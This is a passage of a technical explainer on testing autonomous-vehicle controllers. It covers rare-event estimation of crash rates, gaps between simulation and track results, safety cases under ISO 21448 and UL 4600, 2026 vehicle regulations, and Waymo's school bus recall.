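Suppose the controller also fails when the disturbance is below −4. The true rate doubles to 6.3 in 100,000, but the sampler centred on 4 still gives an estimate of 3.2. The chance that any of its 450 draws falls below −4 is less than one in a trillion. The standard error calculated from the runs is still about 10%, and repeating the runs with new random seeds gives the same wrong estimate.

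This estimator is unbiased, but that is of little use here. Its average equals the true rate only if it includes extremely rare draws with very large weights. A draw at −4, for example, would have a weight of about 26 billion, and no team will ever run enough tests to see one.

Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) prove in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* that this danger is general. In their version of the example, the true relative error grows exponentially as failures become rarer, while the error calculated from the runs looks acceptable. A search that converges on one failure mode, as adaptive stress testing did with the truck, would produce this kind of sampler.

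The remedy is to centre part of the sampler on each failure region. For example, the team can draw half of its disturbances from a normal distribution centred on 4 and half from one centred on −4. If it calculates the weights from the combined distribution, about 450 draws in total again give a 10% error. The failure modes found by sorting the fail cases are a good starting point for choosing the centres.

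But the team has to know that both regions exist. Plain sampling would need about 95,000 runs for a 95% chance of at least one failure below −4. That is far fewer than 3.2 million but about 200 times as many as 450, so importance sampling reduces the runs needed to measure known failures much more than those needed to rule out unknown ones.

Arief and colleagues try to get around this by estimating an upper limit on the failure rate instead of the rate itself. They train a neural network on earlier passes and failures to identify a region that should contain every failure, even if it also includes some passes. They then find the most likely points in each part of that region and centre a sampler on each.

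The guarantee that no failure lies outside the region requires, roughly, that increasing a disturbance never turns a failure back into a pass. Some driving controllers violate this condition, including those that handle a hard merge but crash in an easier one.

Subset simulation is another way to estimate the probability of a rare failure. It multiplies several larger probabilities instead of measuring the tiny one directly. In the one-sided example, 10% of disturbances exceed 1.28, 10% of those exceed 2.33, 10% of those exceed 3.09, and 10% of those exceed 3.72. About 32% of the disturbances above 3.72 also exceed 4, so the probability of exceeding 4 is about 0.1⁴ × 0.32, or 3.2 in 100,000.

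With 1,000 independent runs at each of the five stages, the standard error would be about 20%. In practice, each stage makes small changes to the most dangerous conditions from the stage before, so the runs resemble one another and the error is larger. Arief and colleagues warn that this method can also miss failures without any sign that it has done so. Practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* already use similar techniques and see scenarios with many parameters as the main difficulty.

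### Estimates from 2018 to 2026

In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues applied importance sampling to complete learned controllers. They trained simulated drivers on recordings of a Californian motorway and put five of them around the ego vehicle on a 2-kilometre stretch. They estimated how often the time to collision would fall below a threshold, using a sampler chosen by the cross-entropy method. This sampler produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as plain sampling.

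Their results also suggest that importance sampling may have missed some failures. For one controller and a threshold of 0.19 seconds, 1.3 million plain runs gave a rate of 133 in 100,000, with a standard error of 3. Importance sampling with 100,000 runs gave 108, with a standard error of 10. It gave the lower estimate in seven of the eight comparisons across both controllers. A sampler that overlooked some dangerous conditions would produce this pattern, but the pattern isn't proof, because the comparisons overlap: runs below one threshold are also below the higher ones.

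Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) reported much larger speed-ups, of 1,000 to 100,000 times, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They trained the surrounding cars to make dangerous manoeuvres at the right moments. According to Michigan Engineering (2023), the training used only data from safety-critical moments. The method isn't necessarily that much better than the one from 2018, because rarer failures leave more room for a speed-up.

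Liu and colleagues, whose team overlaps with that of the 2023 study, have since estimated a crash rate for Autoware.Universe. Their method works as follows:

1. Build simulated traffic from recorded driving, in which each driver occasionally overlooks one of the six nearest vehicles for a while.
2. Adjust how often each type of human error occurs until the crashes among simulated human drivers match real crash records.
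3. At each moment of a test, multiply the natural probability of each manoeuvre by nearby cars by the chance that it would cause a crash. To estimate that chance, put a model of a human driver in the ego vehicle's place.
4. Make dangerous manoeuvres more likely for the car that poses the greatest threat, and let the others drive normally.
5. Multiply the weights of all the altered actions in the run, and use the result in the importance-sampling formula.

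For example, if a dangerous merge has a natural probability of 1 in 100,000 at a given moment and the test raises this to 1 in 100, a crash that follows counts as a thousandth of a crash.

Liu and colleagues estimated from about 3,500 laps of a simulated test town with roundabouts and traffic lights that Autoware has 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles. That is about 1,000 times the rate of the average driver in Michigan, who has 3.0 crashes per million miles. A controller that failed in 3.2 of every 100,000 cut-ins and met a cut-in every 10 miles would have 3.2 crashes per million miles from cut-ins alone.

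The conclusion that Autoware.Universe is far less safe than a human driver seems secure, but the factor of 1,000 is uncertain. The simulation counts collisions at under 5 miles per hour, many of which would not appear in human crash records. On the other hand, Autoware received the true positions of other vehicles, so the estimate excludes crashes caused by missed detections.

An earlier estimate shows how much the choice of human benchmark matters. *TeraSim* (2025) put Autoware.Universe at 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 2,000 times the paper's human rate of 1.86 crashes per million miles. More than half of the fall from 2,000 times to 1,000 in the new estimate comes from its higher human benchmark. With the old benchmark, the new estimate would still be about 1,600 times the human rate.

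Liu and colleagues support their traffic model by noting that its simulated human drivers have 2.93 crashes per million miles, very close to the real figure. This is weaker evidence than it appears, since they had adjusted the model to match crash statistics. The comparison also tests only how human drivers behave around one another, not how they would respond to an autonomous vehicle that stops unexpectedly in a roundabout, as Autoware did.

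Using a human driver model to decide which manoeuvres are dangerous can itself cause the method to miss failures. If Autoware mishandles a manoeuvre that any human would cope with, the method doesn't treat that manoeuvre as dangerous, so it doesn't make it more frequent. Such failures will turn up anyway if the controller crashes every few hundred miles, but they could easily stay hidden if it is as safe as a human.

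The published formula alone is also not enough to reproduce the method. Liu and colleagues' equation for the altered manoeuvre probabilities includes a factor of 3,000, which makes them add up to 3,000 instead of 1. The text instead describes a weighted average of natural and dangerous behaviour, which would give valid probabilities.

### Testing simulated failures on a track

All of these estimates assume that a controller which crashes or passes in simulation would do the same in reality. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested this assumption with a real car running Apollo 3.5. In their scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses, stops partway and then walks on.

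They first built a detailed simulation of the test site, GoMentum Station in California. They varied how long the pedestrian waited before setting off (7 to 15 seconds), how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating (4 to 7 metres) and how long the hesitation lasted (1 to 3 seconds). A run was unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other. Of 1,294 simulated runs, 2% were unsafe.

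The researchers plotted the results and chose seven cases for the track. Two had failed in simulation (F1 and F2). Three had passed but had settings close to those of failing cases (M1 to M3), and two had passed and were surrounded only by other passing cases (S1 and S2). They left out one group of failures, in which the pedestrian waited a long time before setting off, because the track equipment couldn't easily reproduce them.

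On the track, a pulley moved a pedestrian dummy across the road. The equipment couldn't start the dummy automatically at the right moment, so someone started it by hand after a countdown. Setting up took eight people half a day, and about 25 runs took another half day. The 23 runs they report went as follows:

| Case | Smallest distance in simulation (m) | Smallest distances on the track (m) | Unsafe track runs |
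|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 | 2.06 to 6.19 | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | 1.91 | 1.58 to 3.24 | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 4.05 | 7.20 to 7.89 | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 4.78 | 3.40 to 14.38 | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 5.85 | 1.94 to 6.36 | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 5.45 | 2.79 to 8.50 | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | 5.95 | 6.36 to 9.00 | 0 of 2 |

On the track, five of the eight runs of simulated failures were unsafe, including one in which the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 runs of cases that had passed in simulation, 14 were safe. If the simulation and track results were unrelated, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time, assuming the runs were independent. Simulation was therefore a good way to choose track tests.

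It would be a poor way to estimate a failure rate from the same data. If the track results held for all 1,294 cases, the 2% that failed in simulation would contribute 0.02 × 5/8 = 1.3 percentage points to the real failure rate, and the 98% that passed would contribute 0.98 × 1/15 = 6.5. Most real failures would come from cases that passed in simulation.

That calculation is probably too pessimistic, because the one surprise failure came from a case chosen for being close to known failures. But the clearly safe cases were run only five times, and five passes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 45%. To correct a simulated failure rate, a team needs to run randomly chosen simulated passes on the track, as well as simulated failures.

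Fremont and colleagues replayed the logs of the six unsafe runs to find out what went wrong in Apollo. In the collision, the perception module didn't detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In another run, the prediction module predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. The researchers attributed the other four to planning, because Apollo kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and going first. They describe these causes as hypotheses and didn't test them by replacing a module's output and rerunning the case.

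To check how closely the simulator matched reality, the researchers simulated each of four track runs five times, using the timings measured on the track. They compared the car's paths using a measure that combines differences in position and timing. The real path differed from the simulated ones by 0.9 to 1.4 on average, while the simulated ones differed from one another by only 0.2 to 0.4. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator didn't fully capture the effect of a slight uphill slope.

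### Newer comparisons with reality

A small-scale experiment found much larger disagreements, in both directions. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, drove a model car around obstacles on indoor tracks and repeated the runs in a matching simulation. They also drove the real car using simulated sensor data and, in a setup called mixed reality, using real sensor data with virtual obstacles inserted. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane.

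| Controller and track | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality | Fully real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, difficult layout | 5 of 5 failed | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, difficult layout | 0 of 8 failed | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, new room | 0 of 3 failed | not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The end-to-end controller had learned from real camera images, which may be why it failed with simulated ones. In the new room, the real background was unfamiliar and the controller left the lane every time, but the simulation showed no problem. The researchers found the cause of the modular controller's failures by giving it the true positions of the obstacles. All eight real runs then passed, so the simulation had not revealed the perception errors.

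These results show that a simulator can produce too many failures for one controller and too few for another in the same layout, so a single correction factor for the simulator won't work. They come from a model car in two rooms, so they can't show how often such disagreements occur with full-size vehicles. Mixed reality matched the real number of failures every time, but it still needs a real vehicle and runs no faster than real time.

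Liu and colleagues used a similar set-up at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track, with a full-size Lincoln running Autoware.Universe among virtual traffic. They again saw several types of crash, including one with a virtual car that ran a red light. They meant to show that the method works on a track, so the laps don't confirm the simulated crash rate. The laps also don't test perception, because the team again gave the software the true positions of objects.

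Comparing two simulators takes far fewer resources. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) ran a sample of scenarios in both a simple and a detailed simulator and trained a classifier to predict when the two verdicts would match. Its search then used the simple simulator where the classifier predicted agreement and the detailed one elsewhere. On average, it found 2.1 times as many failures confirmed in the detailed simulator as a search that used the detailed simulator alone. However, high agreement between simulators is weak evidence for a failure rate. If 2% of scenarios fail in each simulator, the two agree on at least 96% of scenarios, even if no scenario fails in both.

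*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* treats a failure that appears in all three of its simulators as a true defect, but all three might share a mistake, such as unrealistically perfect sensors.

Other research leaves the question largely open. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the differences between simulation and reality. Only 61 reported measurements of more than one of four things: sensor data, the controller's behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Even these studies don't necessarily show that a difference in, say, camera images changes whether a test passes.

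### What the standard error leaves out

A standard error of 10% covers only random sampling error. An inaccurate traffic model can throw the estimate off by far more, because failure rates depend on the rarest conditions. In the one-sided example, if the disturbance's true standard deviation is 1.1 instead of 1, the failure rate is 14 in 100,000 instead of 3.2, more than four times as high. A team should therefore recalculate its estimate with several traffic models that fit the recordings about equally well, and report the range.

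The estimated failure rate also depends on how simulated drivers behave just before a crash. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) argues that simulations often leave out drivers' emergency reactions. If the other driver never brakes or swerves, a test will produce too many crashes and make them too severe. In some cases it could instead understate the danger, for instance if a real driver would have swerved into a third car.

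The simulator also introduces errors, partly because the vehicle's computer differs from the one running the simulation. In an interview study at several companies, *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), one engineer explained that a learned model may behave differently once it is converted to run on the vehicle, where delays and limited computing power matter. A team should at least run the converted model on the vehicle's hardware before relying on a simulated failure rate.

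Missed failure modes include whole situations that nobody tested. Liu and colleagues' 14 driving skills correspond to crash types that make up 63.3% of crashes reported in the surrounding county. A team that added up failure rates for these situations alone would in effect assume that the controller never crashes in any others.

The estimate applies to only one version of the software. Autoware's developers corrected the roundabout fault after Liu and colleagues reported it, so the corrected version's failure rate may differ. The team can run the same sampled conditions on a new version. If it drew all the disturbances before the runs, it can also keep the same weights, because these don't depend on the controller. But the team built the sampler around the old version's failures, so if the update has created a new failure region, the estimate may fall while the true rate rises.

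## Using fail cases in a safety case and in regulation

A safety case must contain test results and an argument that they are enough. HORIBA MIRA (2023), an engineering firm, describes this argument as a structured account of why the evidence together is complete enough to support the claims. A repaired fail case is evidence that a known fault is gone. A search that finds no failures may also be evidence that few faults remain, but how much weight it should get is disputed.

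### A fragment of a safety case for the cut-in

Suppose a team wants to argue that its controller handles the motorway cut-in. Version 1, the controller from the earlier grid, starts braking 0.5 seconds after the other car crosses the line. It crashes in 8 of the 548 combinations of speeds and gap, or 800 of the 54,800 tests. Version 2 shortens the delay to 0.4 seconds and passes every test.

The team has also kept back 500 cut-ins, drawn at random from the same ranges with the same exclusions, and version 2 crashes in three of them. At a closing speed of 12 metres per second, for example, the fixed rule in Regulation 157 treats a crash as avoidable at any gap above 16.2 metres, but version 2 needs 16.8 metres to avoid one. About 0.6% of the random cut-ins have gaps between the rule's threshold and what version 2 needs, but none of the grid's tests do.

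Version 3 starts braking after 0.3 seconds. It passes the grid and a new set of 500 random cut-ins. The fragment might then look like this.

The claim is that when another car cuts in at a steady, lower speed on a dry motorway, version 3 avoids every collision that the fixed rule treats as avoidable.

The argument is that the ranges cover the cut-ins the vehicle will meet, version 3 passes throughout those ranges, and the simulator predicts what the real vehicle does.

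| Evidence | What it supports | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges taken from traffic recordings | The search covers real cut-ins | Gaps under 5 metres are missing, and the other car never brakes after cutting in |
| 54,800 grid tests, all passed | Version 3 passes throughout the ranges | Version 2 passed the same tests |
| 500 fresh random tests, all passed | No large region of failure lies between the grid points | A failure rate of up to 0.6% would fit this result |
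| 803 earlier fail cases, all now passed | The repairs worked | The team designed version 3 to pass them |
| 12 cut-ins on a track, with gaps within half a metre of the simulated ones | The simulator is accurate enough | One vehicle, in daylight |

The claim covers every avoidable collision, which is more than the tests support. The team could weaken the claim or run many more tests.

The team would do better to log when braking starts and how hard it is. If braking always starts within 0.35 seconds and immediately reaches 6 metres per second squared, the stopping formula covers every gap and speed, including those between the tests. The team then only has to show that braking always behaves this way, for instance by showing that nothing in the code can delay it for longer. This is much easier for a programmed rule than for a neural network.

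### What an assessor should ask for

An assessor who receives this fragment should first check the oracle, including how many crashes the team discarded as unavoidable and whether those crashes would still be discarded under a different reference driver. For about a quarter of the collisions that Xiao and colleagues generated, whether the crash counted as unavoidable depended on the choice of reference driver, so a single count can hide a lot of disagreement.

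The ranges should come with a reason for each limit and exclusion. If many earlier failures lay at the edge of a range, the range was probably too narrow, and there may be more failures just outside it.

The assessor should also ask about every search the team ran, including the ones it abandoned. Depending on one setting, the search in the truck study caused a crash in 96% of runs or in 3%, so a team could mislead an assessor by reporting only its weakest search. For each search, the team should report how many runs it used, how random sampling performed with the same number of runs, and which planted faults the search found.

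Some failures will remain unrepaired. Kim and colleagues patched four of the 15 causes they found in Apollo's planner, which left 11 causes and 334 of the 520 hazardous behaviours. This was reasonable for research, but a company in the same position should list each remaining cause, how severe its failures are, how often the conditions that trigger them occur, why it hasn't been repaired, and what protects people in the meantime. The protection could include restricting where the vehicle drives, such as keeping it off roads with a certain type of junction.

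The assessor needs to know who kept the held-out tests and how often anyone looked at them. It is safest for the assessor to draw these tests after the team has frozen the software. The software version in the test logs should also match the version that will go into the vehicles.

### How ISO 21448 sorts scenarios

ISO 21448 is an international standard for harm caused by a vehicle that works as built but isn't good enough, such as one whose detector recognises other cars too late. A companion standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults that make a system deviate from its specified behaviour. Most fail cases in simulation belong under ISO 21448, which sorts scenarios into four groups:

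| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Fail cases not yet repaired | Tests that the controller passes |
| Unknown | Failures that nobody has found | Situations that nobody has tested and that would go well |

Before the team tests version 1, all 548 combinations are unknown. Testing the grid moves 8 of them to the known hazardous group and 540 to the known safe group. The first repair moves those 8 to the safe group. The random tests then find three more crashes, which had been in the unknown hazardous group.

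Scenarios can also move back, because a pass strictly applies only to the software version tested. After an update, the result is uncertain until the team reruns the test. No search can show that the unknown hazardous group is empty, so the team can only argue that any scenarios left in it are rare enough or mild enough to accept.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, describe the standard's process, which runs roughly as follows:

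1. Specify the system, including its operational design domain.
2. Identify hazards, rate them and decide how much risk is acceptable.
3. Look for weaknesses in the system and for the triggering conditions that expose them.
4. Test the known hazardous scenarios, then explore to find unknown ones.
5. Change the system if the risk is too high at any step. Otherwise, evaluate the risk that is left.
6. After release, watch for new problems and feed them back into the process.

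Failure search is most obviously useful in the fourth step, but fail cases also help with the third. A single missed detection is often harmless, so Czarnecki and Kuwajima work backwards from a crash to the pattern of errors that would cause it, such as a detector repeatedly missing the same object.

In the 15-metre cut-in, the ego vehicle has to start braking within 1.2 seconds. If the planner takes 0.3 seconds, perception can miss the other car for at most 0.9 seconds, or nine frames in a row at ten frames a second. This turns one fail case into a requirement that the perception team can test by itself. A closer cut-in would give a stricter requirement, so the team should use the hardest avoidable case.

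*Enhancing Safety Assurance for Automated Driving Systems by Supporting Operation Simulation* (Su, Kang and colleagues, 2023) proposes automating this feedback. The software injects faults into a simulated vehicle, classifies the failures and adds the findings to the design models. In a small case study, an object detector did well by day and at dawn but was vulnerable when something blocked part of the camera's view. The study doesn't show whether the method would find less obvious weaknesses.

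### What ISO 34502 and UL 4600 require

ISO 34502, the source of the motorway catalogue described earlier, gives guidance on scenario-based testing. The tester derives scenarios from foreseeable difficulties in perception, traffic and vehicle control. The system should avoid any collision that is both reasonably foreseeable and preventable. A preventable collision is the same idea as a valid failure, so someone again has to choose a reference driver.

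UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case and an independent assessment of it. It has long lists of topics that the safety case must address or give a reason for leaving out, but it sets no pass mark and prescribes no particular driving tests. It also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether a claim still holds once vehicles are on the road. For the cut-in, a good indicator would be how often braking starts more than 0.35 seconds after a car crosses the line, because this could show that the claim is false before anyone crashes.

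A company could satisfy UL 4600 without using any of the search methods described earlier, as long as it had a good argument for the tests it did use. Following the standard therefore doesn't show that anyone searched hard for failures, though the standard is useful for finding gaps in an argument.

### What the rules required in December 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted a global technical regulation on automated driving and a UN regulation under which authorities can approve automated vehicles. Both require an audited safety management system, a safety case, and testing in simulation, on tracks and on roads. UN News reports that virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria. The drafts rely more on the safety case and on monitoring vehicles in service than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria, according to a meeting record on GlobalAutoRegs,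 a site that tracks vehicle rules.

Neither text bound manufacturers directly in December 2026. A formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object to UN Regulation No. 185. If no more than a fifth object, it will take effect around the end of January 2027. The global technical regulation depends on national action. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026) explains that each country that signed the underlying agreement is expected to start bringing some or all of the text into its own rules, but can give notice that it won't.

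The UN standard is that of a competent and careful human driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* records a proposal that manufacturers explain how they apply it, with no approach presumed better than another. This flexibility is sensible for a rule that must cover many kinds of vehicle, but it means two companies could reach different verdicts on the same crash. An authority should therefore ask for results under at least two driver models.

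Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* notes that a system can't rely on learning that changes it while it drives. This makes fail cases more useful, because a test result would mean very little if the controller had changed since the test.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already regulates fully automated vehicles in the EU. It sets performance requirements and tests, and requires manufacturers to document that the system is free of unreasonable risk in the relevant scenarios. The annexes cover traffic scenarios, physical tests and the credibility of simulation. According to *EU ADS Type Approval*, a 2026 amendment added automated valet parking and began to lift the limit on production numbers for that use.

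In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for authorising vehicles and licensing operators. *UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026) reports that the detailed rules were still to come as of July. China published a mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July. It covers systems that drive themselves with a person ready to take over, and systems that do so without one within set conditions. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the standard applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028.

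The United States has no federal performance standard for automated driving. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes a rulemaking that began in March and should lead to one. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against the existing federal standards, so a company whose vehicle meets them can deploy it without submitting a safety case to NHTSA. State permits are separate, and California has used its own powers to restrict Waymo.

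### Who runs the tests and who sees the failures

In all of these systems, the company runs most of the tests. Under European type approval, an authority or a technical service it appoints also checks the documents and carries out or witnesses some tests. The UN texts are similar. According to Sidley, the draft would have authorities judge the evidence and allow them to require demonstrations, audits or further testing. A few confirmatory tests can expose a badly wrong simulator but are far too few to find rare failures, so the authority depends on the company's own search for them.

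Duties to report failures mostly concern events on the road. The UN draft required manufacturers to report critical and significant occurrences, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems*. The authority would learn of a simulated crash through the safety case, if at all, and the public would probably never hear of it.

A US order requires companies to report certain crashes to NHTSA, which publishes the reports. NHTSA received 517 reports of crashes involving automated driving systems between June and December 2025. Between June 2025 and July 2026, its follow-up with companies, including makers of driver-assistance systems, contributed to seven investigations and seven recalls. The order covers only crashes, so companies may not have to report a vehicle that breaks a traffic rule without hitting anything.

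Companies that want an exemption from federal vehicle standards, usually for up to 2,500 vehicles a year, disclose somewhat more. NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions* suggests test reports as evidence for a new safety feature and lists UL 4600 among the processes a company might describe. The general instructions do not require a list of simulated failures. NHTSA publishes applications, except for the parts it treats as confidential.

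A company can reasonably keep some fail cases private, because they can reveal how its software works and because publishing held-out tests would spoil them. These are reasons to show the cases to an assessor in confidence, but they don't justify withholding the number and severity of unrepaired failures, which would give away very little.

### How Waymo tests collision avoidance

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how Waymo tests its system in conflicts that another road user starts and that require urgent action, such as a close cut-in. Waymo's engineers collect examples from human crashes, Waymo's own driving and experts who know the vehicle and its operational design domain. They then run these situations in simulation, using sensor data from roads or a test track as well as simulated sensor data.

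Waymo compares its software with a reference driver who is sober, alert and always watching the conflict, measuring collisions and the risk of serious injury for both. In a related 2022 study of reconstructed fatal crashes, the software avoided 75% of the collisions and the reference driver avoided 62.5%.

This is a demanding standard, because many real drivers are distracted or drunk. A controller can do better than the reference driver overall and still crash in a few cases that the reference driver avoids. Totals can hide these cases, but they are valid failures and belong in the safety case.

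The method also relies more on collected situations than on search that steers towards failure. This keeps the tests realistic, but they will miss any conflict that nobody has recorded or thought of. The method focuses on collisions that other road users provoke, so it isn't designed to detect when a car breaks a traffic rule on a quiet street.

### The school bus recall

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars sometimes slowed or stopped for such a bus and then drove past it. NHTSA opened its first investigation in October 2025 after a video from Atlanta. Schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and those in Atlanta reported six, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête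 sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026).

Waymo told NHTSA that it had finished updating the software on 17 November 2025, and it filed a recall on 10 December. *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the recall covered 3,067 vehicles. The filing reported no collisions (The Machine Record, *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its*), so crash reports alone would have been a poor way to find this problem.

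The update did not end the violations. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to assess whether the remedy was adequate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports, citing the agency's filing, that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the update, though the total is hidden. Waymo says it has had no school bus citations since March.

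The update may have had an effect even if most of the incidents happened after it. Suppose there were six incidents a month for three months before the update and three a month for eight school months afterwards. There would be 18 incidents before and 24 after, even though the monthly rate had halved. The size of the fleet and the number of people watching for violations may also have changed. Waymo's figure isn't conclusive either, since a car can pass a bus without anyone issuing a citation. The cause of the later incidents is still under investigation.

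A search could probably have found the original failure. A tester could vary four approach positions, three road layouts, five timings for the stop arm, four levels of light and whether the car ahead drives past the bus. That makes 480 tests, which would take just over four days on one machine at 13 minutes each.

The test oracle would need a rule that the car must not pass the bus while the stop arm is out, because an oracle that checked only for collisions would count every run with no child in the road as a success. The test would also have to continue until the bus drove away. If it ended when the car first stopped, it would miss the violation that came just afterwards.

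The same tests, with new positions and timings, would have been a reasonable check of the update. But they might have missed a fault that depends on how a real camera records flashing lights, or on something outside the controller. Until the cause is public, nobody outside the company can tell whether its tests left out the situation or included it and produced the wrong result.

### Whether a clean search is evidence of safety

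There is a strong argument for using failure search only to find defects. A search can find no failures because the controller is good or because the search is bad, and the result looks the same either way. If finding no failures helps a company get approval, the company also has a reason to search less well. NCC Group, a consultancy, warns more generally that under goal-based rules, "safe enough" can come to mean whatever is easiest to measure. This could happen with the number of simulated tests passed, which is very easy to measure.

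Adaptive search is also legally difficult to use in a United States federal vehicle standard, which has to be stated in objective terms, with test procedures that let a manufacturer make sure its vehicle complies. The search gives each controller different tests, so a manufacturer can't know in advance which tests its vehicle will face. A regulator could instead fix a set of cases, but developers would then tune their software to those cases.

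Ignoring a search that finds no failures would, however, discard useful information. This kind of evidence has already been accepted in aviation, where the results of adaptive stress testing became part of the case for certifying ACAS X. ISO 21448 expects developers to search for unknown hazardous scenarios, which would make little sense if the results could never affect the assessment of the vehicle's safety.

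How much a clean result should count depends on how good the search is at finding faults, and a team can measure this by planting some. Suppose an assessor thinks there is an even chance that the controller has a certain kind of serious fault. If the search found 18 of 20 planted faults of that kind, it misses about one in ten. A clean result then lowers the chance of a real fault to

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) = 9%.

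If the search found only 4 of the 20, a clean result lowers the chance only to 44%, so it adds little to a safety case.

The calculation assumes that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones. They are probably harder to find, because people plant faults they can imagine, so the 9% is probably too optimistic. Even so, a search that finds nothing deserves some weight as evidence against the kinds of fault it can find if its detection rate has been measured, and almost none otherwise, however many tests were run. An independent assessor should choose the planted faults, since the company could otherwise choose ones that its search finds easily.
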